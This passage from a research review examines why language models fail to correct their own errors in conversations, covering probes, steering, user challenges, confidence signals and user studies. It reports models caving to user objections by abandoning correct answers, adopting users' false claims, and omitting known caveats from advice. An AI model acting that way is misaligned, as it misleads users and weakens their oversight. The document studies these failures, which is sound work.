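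Even a clear internal sign of an error may not lead to a correction. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, 2026) found that a model's activations distinguished hazards almost perfectly, although its replies missed many of them. One steering method corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and undid 4 of 65 correct detections. Another corrected 17 of 85 but undid 25 of 47, which was no better than a random change to the activations.

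Signs of doubt in the text can also influence the model. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that models rarely lowered their stated confidence at the step where they made a mistake, but did respond when the researchers inserted expressions of uncertainty.

Researchers could test the full argument by placing the same wrong answer after a conversation about its subject and after an equally long one about something else, then measuring the reading and the retraction rate in each case. If the argument is right, retractions should fall mainly after the conversation on the same subject. A similar fall after both would suggest that context length is the cause. Researchers could then steer the reading back towards "wrong" and see whether retractions increased again.

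### Is the probe measuring belief?

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that their probe's readings follow the role a model is playing rather than what it believes. In one scripted conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched with the speaker, which a settled belief wouldn't do. Role-play could also explain why conversations had more effect than stories, which don't cast the model as someone who holds the strange view.

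The probe might instead track whether the model will stand by its answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know." The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right. In two Gemma models, activations recorded just after the answer, before the prompt introduced the choice, already reflected which option the model would pick. The part of the activations linked to the choice was largely separate from the part linked to correctness. In Gemma 4, steering along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model withheld its answer. Similarly, Tran found a probe in Qwen2.5-7B whose score rose on wrong answers that the model kept.

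A probe trained on true and false statements may partly detect whether a statement fits the surrounding text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones and false with false. The model learned to separate the two because the distinction helped it predict the text. If large models learn in a similar way, a probe could classify a claim about the power of chakras as true in a conversation that takes chakras for granted, because the claim fits that conversation.

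Context might also change how a model represents truth, so that an old probe measures the wrong thing. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma) compared the directions that separate true from false statements with and without context in four models. The directions were very different in the early layers and more alike in the middle ones. But a general change of direction can't easily explain the reversals in Gemma, because the same probe still worked on general facts in the same conversations. Probe scores can also drift but remain useful. *Don't Ask* (2026) tracked probe scores for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity over ten turns in eight models. The scores changed most between the first two turns, but the probes could still tell high from low levels of each trait afterwards.

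Even if the probe measures a role or a commitment to an answer rather than belief, a conversation that changes the role or commitment could still stop the model from retracting the answer. The remedy might differ from the one for a changed belief, though, because a model playing a role may still have the right information and use it once the role changes.

A more serious problem for the argument is that an internal direction may have a different effect later in a conversation, so a "wrong" reading that leads a model to retract an early answer may not lead it to retract a later one. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma along a direction that made it answer "yes" more often when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it answer "no" more often to questions about chakras. For questions about consciousness, the steering had a similar effect before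 and after the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues took this direction from the token before the answer, while Yang and Jia steered at the end of the answer, so the result may not carry over to retraction.

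## What a user's challenge does and does not correct

A model may be able to give the right answer but not do so until asked. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) tested this with Minerva-7B, a small open model trained on Italian and English text, by putting false versions of 25 facts into five kinds of prompt. One kind took the falsehood for granted and asked about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" The model accepted 18 of the 25 falsehoods. The other four kinds asserted the falsehood, for example by citing an invented source, and then asked for the truth. The model got between one and four of the 25 wrong on each of these.

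The comparison changes both how the prompt presents the falsehood and what it asks about. Davide and Collovà say that the question stayed the same, but their London example suggests otherwise. Still, Minerva could produce most of the right answers and usually didn't give them when the question was about something else. In 25 of its 29 errors across all the prompts, the right name was among the ten highest-ranked words at some point in its later layers. When Davide and Collovà removed the direction for the false name from the activations, the model gave the right answer in 11 of these 25 cases and a worse answer in 3. When they instead removed the direction used by a probe that detected false premises with 77% accuracy, it corrected none.

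Larger models also leave doubts out of their replies. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four commercial models business statistics that showed a correlation but didn't establish a cause. For instance, firms that adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. Okumura asked for either an academic assessment or management advice, and counted a reply as cautious if it named a specific problem with inferring a cause. In a second experiment, Okumura followed the advice with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

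| Model | Cautious in academic assessment | Cautious in advice | Cautious in advice, second experiment | After the request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 98.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 73.3% |

When asked to reconsider, each model added caution to between 71.4% and 100% of its replies that had lacked it. The academic results show that the models could recognize the problem, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the bad advice. But the request to reconsider indicated what to check. Caution was also the right response in every scenario, so the experiment can't show whether the same request would make a model doubt a sound conclusion.

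### Separating the objection from the answer

Users often object without saying what is wrong. In 2023 Philippe Laban and others ran the FlipFlop experiment and found that asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy, as Tran recounts. In other studies, the user objected and proposed a different answer in the same message, so it is unclear which of the two changed the model's reply.

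Tran tested the two separately by trying more messages in the branched trivia conversations described earlier, where Qwen2.5-7B had got 119 answers right and 81 wrong.

| User's message | Wrong answers corrected, of 81 | Right answers lost, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again, adding not to change unless sure | 0 | 5 |
| "Again, briefly." | 4 | 12 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong | 12 | 71 |
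| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong and states a wrong one | 0 | 30 |

When the user stated the right answer without objecting, the model corrected 57 errors. Adding an objection raised this only to 65. When the user did both, at least 80% of the apparent changes from right to wrong were grading errors. An objection alone mostly made the model abandon right answers.

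The model didn't seem to distinguish right answers from wrong ones when a user proposed them. It switched to the user's right answer in about 70% of the cases where it had been wrong, and to the user's wrong answer in about 65% of the cases where it had been right. Oddly, it kept its right answer more often when the user also said that the model was mistaken.

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, was more selective. It corrected 50 of its roughly 60 errors when the user objected with the right answer, and abandoned only 8 of its roughly 140 correct answers when the user objected with a wrong one. A model can therefore distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones, even if Qwen2.5-7B rarely did.

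Supplying the right answer worked better across models and question sets. In every full-sized comparison that Tran kept, an objection that stated the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Rewording the messages in 27 everyday ways didn't change the pattern. Messages without an answer led to corrections in an average of 2.6% of all 200 answers, compared with 27.5% for messages that named the right one.

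### Errors that survive being asked again

When Tran first asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, the model corrected none of its 81 wrong answers. Tran kept repeating the request, and the model had corrected three by the tenth turn (one turn is a message and its reply). Asking the original question in a new conversation corrected none. Stating the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording, and a hedged suggestion worked about as well as a firm one.

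Tran then repeated the test on more questions and models. The table shows the share of persistent errors that each step corrected.

| Model | Persistent errors | Asking again | New conversation | Option to abstain | Stating the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, first set | 81 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, larger set | 230 | 3% | 5% | 0% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 160 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 89% |
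| Mistral-7B | 139 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% |

The reset's failure isn't very surprising, because Tran had the models always choose the most likely token, so the same question in a new conversation should usually produce the same answer. The models had also made these errors in their first replies, before anything in the conversation could mislead them, so the result doesn't show whether a reset helps with errors caused by a long conversation.

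Random word choice wouldn't necessarily help a model correct its answer. *Too Consistent to Detect*, by Tan, Sun and colleagues, describes "self-consistent errors", where a model gives the same wrong answer in repeated random samples. Errors that vary between samples become much rarer as models grow, but self-consistent errors don't.

Letting the model abstain made it withdraw wrong answers but didn't produce right ones. When Tran told Qwen2.5-7B to reply "ABSTAIN" if it wasn't confident, it withheld 94% of its persistent errors, but also 62% of the answers it had got right both times. That comes to about 76 wrong answers and 71 right ones, so users could learn little from the abstentions about which answers to distrust.

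Evidence from a document rarely helped unless it contained the answer. Tran gave four models the most relevant sentence a search had found for each question. They corrected 90 of 111 persistent errors when the sentence contained the right answer and 20 of 330 when it didn't. Sentences without the answer also did harm. When Tran gave the models the best-ranked one for questions they had answered correctly, their accuracy fell from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

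### Four signals of confidence

Tran also tested whether four measures of the model's confidence showed which answers to trust after a challenge. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is. Likelihood is the average probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. The third measure is a probe trained to recognize right answers in the first turn and left unchanged afterwards. The fourth, P(True), is the probability that the model chooses "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false. All four run from 0 to 1, and the table shows their average changes in Qwen2.5-7B.

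| User's message | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 59.5% → 57.0% | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 59.5% → 44.5% | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 59.5% → 84.5% | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

The model's stated confidence fell even when its accuracy rose by 25 points. When the user only asked again, the likelihood the model assigned to its answer rose, perhaps because repeating an answer makes its words easier to predict. The probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. P(True) barely changed on average, except when the user pushed for a wrong answer. It then fell by 0.85 on the answers the model changed from right to wrong.

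P(True) was also the only signal that ranked answers well both before and after this pressure. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher 85% of the time before and 86% afterwards. Likelihood fell from 85% to 63%, and the probe from 85% to 65%. Stated confidence rose from 56% to 73%.

These exact patterns may not apply to other models. Stated confidence fell consistently only in Qwen2.5-7B, and the probe's rise on persistent errors replicated on new questions only in Qwen2.5-7B and, more weakly, in Llama-3-8B. But the signals also conflicted in the other models, so a user can't assume that a less confident reply is less accurate.

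### Room to reconsider

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, got much better results from an objection that didn't suggest an answer. Lee gave small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, a science test. After each answer, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then reply, up to a fixed length. Lee added "Final answer: (" after the reply and recorded the letter the model gave the highest probability of coming next, so even a reply that was cut off produced an answer.

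| Model and test | Reply limit in tokens | Accuracy before | Correction rate | Cave rate | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2% | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5% | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 |
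| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 59.0% | 27.3% | 16.9% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0% | 33.7% | 19.7% | +2.2 |

With the higher token limit, correction rates rose far more than cave rates. All three Qwen comparisons went from a loss or no clear change to a gain unlikely to be due to chance. OLMo's gains could be due to chance. Half of Qwen3-4B's replies on MMLU ran past 396 tokens when the limit allowed, so a limit of 96 cut most of them off. Tests with low token limits therefore make models look worse at correcting themselves than they are.

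The challenge may not explain all of the gain. Each model's first answer was a single letter with no working, so its reply to the challenge was its first chance to reason about the question. Asking the model for an explanation, or having it reason before its first answer, might have brought the same gain, but Lee didn't test either.

OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its replies by conceding, with phrases such as "I apologize", but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers, so an apology is poor evidence that the model has changed its answer.

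Lee also tested whether caving and correcting come from the same tendency to change an answer. Lee trained a probe on activations from after the challenge but before the reply to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. With short replies, the same probe also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon. With 1,024 tokens for the reply, it no longer did, even though the activations didn't depend on the reply's length. This suggests that a model without room to reason tends to hold or drop an answer whether or not it's right, and that reasoning lets it treat right and wrong answers differently.

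Steering had the same limitation. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without any working, Lee's steering reduced its cave rate from 6.1% to zero, but its correction rate also fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. The gain in resistance came almost entirely from the model being less willing to change any answer, right or wrong. Lee didn't repeat this test on Qwen3-4B with full replies.

### When a challenge raises accuracy

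If a user challenges every answer, the effect depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the challenge, *c* the correction rate and *k* the cave rate. The model corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and loses a share *k* of its right ones, so:

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

The challenge raises accuracy when (1 − a)c is greater than ak. Adding ac to both sides gives c > a(c + k), and dividing by c + k gives the break-even rule:

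a < c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with 1,024 tokens, the break-even accuracy is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or 76.1%. The model started below that, at 66.0%, so the challenge should help. It should correct 0.34 × 0.432 = 14.7% of all answers and spoil 0.66 × 0.136 = 9.0%. The net gain is 5.7 points, as Lee found.

In Tran's trivia test, by contrast, an objection that didn't supply an answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 59.5% to 30.0%. The model corrected 14.8% of its wrong answers but abandoned 59.7% of its right ones. At those rates the break-even accuracy is about 20%, and an objection helps only a model that starts below it.

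*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) and *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng) independently reached the same rule. In their version, a challenge raises accuracy only if the ratio of the correction rate *c* to the cave rate *k* exceeds the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 75% accuracy, the correction rate must be more than three times the cave rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times the cave rate, so if the cave rate is above about 5.3%, the challenge lowers accuracy even if the model corrects every error. If the user objects only to wrong answers, as in one of the video tests, the challenge can't make the model abandon a right answer.

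The rule also shows why accuracy before and after a challenge isn't enough to judge self-correction. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. As Reitich points out, it could have corrected none of its nine errors and made eight right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 right answers wrong. Both cases end at 183, but the correction rate is 0% in the first and 100% in the second.

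The rates *c* and *k* are not fixed traits of a model either. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems after reading another's worked solution, and both rates changed depending on which model read the other's work. Llama 3.2, which got 83.8% right on its own, corrected 32 of its 81 errors after reading Mistral's solutions but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones. Mistral, which got only 34.6% right on its own, corrected 263 of its 327 errors after reading Llama's solutions and replaced 10 of its 173 right answers with wrong ones.

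### Challenging the same answer again and again

Suppose a user challenges Qwen3-4B on 1,000 questions and keeps repeating the objection whatever the model answers. If the rates stay at 43.2% and 13.6%, accuracy changes as follows.

| Challenge | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 147 | 90 | 71.7% |
| Second | 122 | 98 | 74.2% |
| Third | 112 | 101 | 75.2% |
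| Fourth | 107 | 102 | 75.7% |

As accuracy rises, the model has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones. The net gain shrinks until corrections and new errors are equal, at about 103 each per round, when accuracy reaches the break-even point of 76.1%. A model that started at 90% with the same rates would fall towards 76.1%.

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times after each answer. On multiple-choice math questions, "You are wrong" lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy from 31.5% to as low as 19.1%. Its estimated stationary accuracy, the level it would settle at if the challenges continued, was 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Repeating the question to Gemini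 1.5 Flash without any such phrase changed its accuracy by at most 2.8 points, so the phrases themselves caused most of the loss in accuracy.

Accuracy can also rise without the model finding any mistakes. On the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-nano started at around 10% accuracy and gained about two points with each phrase. He and colleagues suggest that the model was switching between guesses. When nearly every answer is wrong, even random changes will correct more answers than they spoil.

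A model with two constant rates predicted accuracy after nine challenges fairly well. For "Think again", its prediction was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini. However, the stationary accuracy can lie well outside the observed range. For "Are you sure?", it was 25.8% for Gemini, whose accuracy never fell below 36.4% during the experiment.

The rates might not stay constant, for example because the model corrects its easy errors first, as may have happened in the video test. Reitich found that average rates predict poorly when the mix of questions changes. For arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity, predictions for a single level were off by an average of 7.1 points with one overall pair of rates and 3.8 points with separate rates for each level.

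Another reason is that in a chat, the model can see its earlier answers and the user's objections to them, so its next answer can depend on more than whether its last one was right. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the two rates as constant for each question, but in its setup the model receives only its latest answer. On a question with four options, if the user has objected to B and then C, the model might choose between A and D, or return to B because the objection to C is more recent.

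### Why the trivia and multiple-choice results differ

Tran concludes that objections almost never repair errors, while Lee finds that a bare objection can repair 43.2% of them, but only when the model can write a longer reply. The results are much closer when both models have little room to reply. The objection corrected 14.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors in Tran's trivia test, and 12.3% of Qwen3-4B's errors in Lee's test when replies were limited to 96 tokens. The cave rates differed more, at 59.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.4% for Qwen3-4B.

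Longer replies should help more with reasoning than with recall, because a model can rework a faulty calculation but can't work out the name of a painter it doesn't know. Many of Tran's questions tested recall. Even on grade-school math, though, "Try again" corrected only 10.3% of persistent errors when the models had to give short answers, compared with 43.7% when the user stated the right answer. The type of question therefore can't fully explain why so few errors were corrected, and Tran acknowledges that step-by-step reconsideration might repair errors that these messages didn't.

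The answer format also affects how often a changed answer is right. On a four-option question, a model that drops a wrong option and picks another at random will be right a third of the time, whereas a random change to an open trivia answer will almost never be right. Luck may account for some of Lee's 43.2%, but it can't account for all of it, since random picks would correct only a third of the wrong answers even if the model changed every one.

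A chance to reason may also help most when the model hasn't reasoned yet. He and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku work step by step from its first answer onward, then repeated "Are you sure?" with a reworded version of the question each time. Its accuracy on math questions fell from 81.2% to as low as 71.5%. With "You are wrong", it fell from 80.4% to 50.0%. GPT-4o lost between about 2.5 and 5.4 points when tested the same way on MMLU. These models started with more right answers to lose than Lee's did on MMLU, and the rewording may have confused them. But letting a model reply in full doesn't guarantee that a challenge will help.

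The most useful challenge depends on the kind of mistake. If a model gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and the user has a source that says 1937, stating that date is more useful than asking "are you sure?", which may produce a third year. If the model has the right year but has subtracted wrongly, asking it to redo the calculation may be enough.

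## What it costs to leave correction to the user

Users are least likely to catch errors in the answers they depend on most, because they usually ask about things they don't know. A user who doesn't know when a bridge opened has no reason to object if the model says 1932 and the right year is 1937.

A user can still discover the mistake by accident, such as when another source gives 1937, a later reply contradicts the first, or a program crashes. But this can happen after the model has already based other answers on the wrong year. Objecting to every answer as a precaution doesn't work either, because challenges can also lead a model to change correct answers.

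### Failures that draw no complaint

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how often users let a failure pass. They used 100,000 English conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which users had agreed to make public in 2023 and 2024. Language models tagged each conversation for signs such as frustration or an acknowledged correction, and Claude Opus 4.6 then used the tags to detect failures. It found them in 62,557 conversations, counting both false statements and replies that missed what the user wanted.

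| Did the user show that something was wrong? | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| No | 49,368 | 79% |
| Yes | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

Many of these users never wrote back. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object in the chat. In longer conversations, users made no visible complaint about 50% of failures.

Silence doesn't prove that the user missed the problem, since someone who recognizes a bad answer may close the window. The most common pattern was an abrupt, unexplained end to the conversation. In another common pattern, which Potts and Sudhof call "the confidence trap", the model gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. This pattern is closer to the bridge example.

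Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers are often experts who can check the result and are willing to complain. An error that crashes a program is also easier to notice than a wrong date.

Newer models fail less often. Potts and Sudhof had four of them, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests again, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures counted as invisible, but no user read these new answers, so the test can't show whether people have become better at noticing errors. The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of them in a sample of 10,000 conversations, but both models could have made the same mistakes.

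### What users do when they notice trouble

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a random sample of 249,834 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai, from late April and early May 2026. To protect users' privacy, the Stanford researchers didn't read the conversations. They wrote questions, Anthropic had a language model answer them for each conversation, and the researchers received totals for groups of similar conversations.

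The model labeled 49.7% of conversations as having friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress. This isn't an error rate, because friction included vague requests as well as misunderstandings and wrong answers. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user asked for something unclear and the chat model then misread it. Hallucination, where the chat model makes something up, was the main cause in 8.3% of the conversations with friction, or about 4% of all conversations.

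Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. In about half, they corrected the misunderstanding or supplied missing material, and in 22.3% they reworded the request. They started over within the same chat in only 0.8%. Users probably start over more often than that, because the analysis couldn't detect those who opened a new chat.

The labelling model was also instructed to classify friction as productive if it led to clarification, better understanding or improved output, unproductive if it led to confusion, wasted effort or a lack of progress, or mixed. It labelled the outcome productive 76.8% of the time when users corrected a factual error and 81.5% of the time when they challenged the chat model's reasoning.

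A conversation can have a productive outcome and still end with a wrong answer. Suppose the model correctly says 1937, but the user "corrects" it to 1932. If the model apologizes and rewrites the paragraph, the transcript looks like a successful repair even though the rewrite introduced an error.

The researchers also had little evidence that the labels were accurate. They tested the instructions for each question on ten public conversations, where the model's answers initially matched theirs 56% of the time. They then revised the instructions until every answer matched. A perfect score on the same examples they used for the revisions is weak evidence that the model would label new conversations accurately.

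Shao and colleagues found that users tried to fix about 79% of problems, while Potts and Sudhof found that users let about 79% of failures pass. These findings seem contradictory because the studies start from different groups of conversations. Shao and colleagues counted repair attempts only where the labelling model had found friction. If neither the user nor the labelling model noticed a false statement, the conversation counted as free of friction. Potts and Sudhof looked for failures that users hadn't complained about, although their models could also miss a plausible false date.

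Suppose 100 conversations each contain one false statement. Users notice 20 of these statements and object to 16. If the labelling model finds only the false statements that users noticed, the measured repair rate will be 80%, even though users objected to only 16% of all the false statements.

Users don't always check important work more closely. Among the Claude conversations with a definite task, the model rated 12% as high-stakes, such as those about contracts or regulatory filings. These lasted 12.4 turns on average, compared with 6.5 for the least important tasks, and users were less likely to take the output unchanged (13% compared with 21%). But users reworked the output in only 52% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 60% in the next most important group, and more often just asked for explanations. Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters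 most. An explanation from the model that made an error may rest on the same error.

None of this shows whether users stop objecting as a conversation gets longer. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual conversations, which they can't do with the grouped totals.

### When the user is wrong

Users sometimes object to right answers too. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right. Users object to 20 of the 100 wrong answers and 18 of the 900 right ones. If the model changes every answer that users object to, it will correct at most 20 errors and create 18 new ones. The other 80 errors will remain because nobody objected to them.

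Researchers at the University of Arizona tested how seven models respond when the user is wrong. In one test, which Kelley describes in *Study*, the university's announcement of the work, they repeated false statements during a conversation and checked whether the model affirmed them. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least, though the announcement gives no rates. All seven models were more easily misled on obscure topics, where users are also less likely to know the answer.

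Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a pattern the researchers call "reverberation". A user who stops asking after the model agrees will come away more convinced of the false statement, even if the model would have rejected it in its next reply.

Another test used increasingly argumentative messages. DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, mostly because the researchers couldn't reliably interpret its sarcastic answers, so its ranking may reflect the grading more than the model. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all their errors when given a second chance. Kelley doesn't say how many errors that was, or how many right answers the models would have abandoned if given the same chance. All seven models are now old.

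UNESCO and University College London tested newer systems on climate questions and presented the results in a report at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) gives the report's title as *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* The most detailed figures come from a Ukrainian news story, InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026). The best of the 33 models tested got between 88% and 96% of basic facts right. When the researchers repeatedly disputed correct answers from 15 models, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and about 80% of the concessions came at the first objection.

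All 15 models eventually adopted a user's false position, but Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean every model changed every answer. Suppose a model starts with 90 right answers out of 100, roughly the accuracy that Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) gives for English. If it loses 33 of them, it has given in at least once but still kept 57, nearly two thirds of its right answers.

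The 80% is a share of the concessions, not of all the answers. If the 33-point drop covers the whole series of objections, this model would abandon about 26 of its 90 right answers (29%) at the first objection and 7 of the remaining 64 (11%) over all the later ones combined. Most of the harm would therefore come at the first objection, and an answer the model kept at that point would usually stay unchanged through the rest.

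To respond well to an objection, a model has to judge whether the user's evidence supports the claim. According to InternetUA, the best models got 71% to 77% correct on this kind of task, which was worse than they did at recalling facts. Their accuracy on facts was above 88% in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese but 78.3% in Swahili, so someone asking in Swahili had at least 1.8 times as many errors to catch.

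A larger experiment suggests that models give in mostly when they can't work out the answer. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models with reasoning turned off, and two of them again with maximum reasoning. Each faced the same 200 questions and 13 kinds of pressure in four-turn conversations, for a total of 103,939 graded replies. On hard questions, most concessions came from models that couldn't reliably solve the problem, and models that could solve it rarely gave up the right answer. Maximum reasoning cut the share of difficult puzzles on which the two models adopted the user's answer from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

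The wording of the pressure hardly affected whether a reply gave in. The researchers predicted this with a statistical model and measured its fit with McFadden's R², where higher values mean better predictions. Leaving out the type of task lowered R² by 0.485, leaving out the model family lowered it by 0.139, and leaving out the kind of pressure lowered it by only 0.009.

In the climate experiment, however, models often abandoned answers they had got right at first, possibly because a climate fact is harder to recheck than a puzzle. A right first answer can also be a lucky guess. *SPINE* counts a change as giving in only if the model's first reply was right. In that test, the models that resisted pressure better were also more likely to return to the right position after partly giving way.

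### Does admitting a mistake cost trust?

A company might hesitate to have its chatbot point out its own errors, for fear that users will stop trusting it. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 120 people on how corrections affect trust. Each participant chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants rated how strongly they believed the claim.

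After more small talk, the participants received a correction. One group got it from Drew, another from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and the third from a web page. Drew's correction was spontaneous in that no user had objected, although the researchers had planned it. The table shows average ratings of Drew on a scale from 1 to 7 and how far belief in the myth fell.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief, in points |
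|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

The differences in belief could easily be due to chance. But participants trusted Drew about 0.8 points more when it had corrected itself, and rated its expertise higher. One said Drew's willingness to correct its statements "makes him appear more honest." The size of the benefit is uncertain, because plausible differences in trust between the Drew and Dr. Kerry groups ran from about 0.2 to 1.4 points. The main statistics also correspond to 102 participants, 18 fewer than Sen and Lee recruited.

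How participants felt about Drew also seemed to matter. In the group where Drew corrected itself, participants who had shared more about themselves changed their belief more, with a moderate correlation of 0.38. The other two groups showed no clear link.

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but their design can't show that. They measured trust only after the correction, so trust may have fallen in all three groups, but less in Drew's. They also had no group in which the error went uncorrected.

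The experiment therefore eases only part of the company's fear. If users will learn about an error anyway, the chatbot seems to keep more of their trust by telling them itself. But many users never learn about an error, and someone who still believes the spinach myth has no reason to trust Drew less. Admitting the mistake might reduce trust somewhat compared with staying silent, even though silence leaves the user misinformed. Measuring that difference would have required a fourth group that received no correction.

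Some evidence suggests that correcting its own errors may do little harm to people's opinion of an agent, and may even improve it. Sen and Lee cite an earlier experiment by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people rated agents that corrected their own errors as more capable than agents that made none. Those agents handled practical tasks and hadn't built up a friendly relationship with people first.

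Repeated mistakes may be harder to forgive. Sen and Lee tested a single error in a short chat, but a model in a long conversation may have several to admit. They cite research on robots in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after repeated failures. It worked better to show that the system had improved.

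## Ways to restore correction in a long conversation

Researchers have tried to restore self-correction by editing the model's input and by training the model differently. Each attempt also tests an explanation of why correction fails.

Suppose a user wants to fly to Chicago on Friday. The model lists two airports, O'Hare and Midway, and the user picks "the second one". The user sets a $300 limit and, when the model asks about times, writes "Not before 6 p.m." The model misreads this as "before 6 p.m.", looks up the airline's bag fee, and proposes a flight at 4 p.m. The user rejects it without saying why.

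### Deleting the model's replies

A reset removes the misreading, but it also removes the airport, the price limit, the bag fee and the departure time. The user has to state everything again, and the model may misread the request again. Deleting only the model's replies keeps "$300" and "Not before 6 p.m.", but "the second one" then refers to a deleted list.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang and colleagues measured how much such losses matter in practice. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, answer the user's later messages in 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 exchanges, with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each reply with one written from the full history. The table shows how many of the four models did about as well or better with the shorter history.

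| What the model could read | Quality of reply | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the user's messages | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Only the new message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The standard for "about as well" was lenient, allowing a gap of up to ten percentage points between the confidence intervals. Still, Huang and colleagues first reported up to a tenfold reduction in context, which a later version of the paper puts at roughly eightfold. Summaries also made the new replies about a quarter shorter, partly because the models stopped repeating old material.

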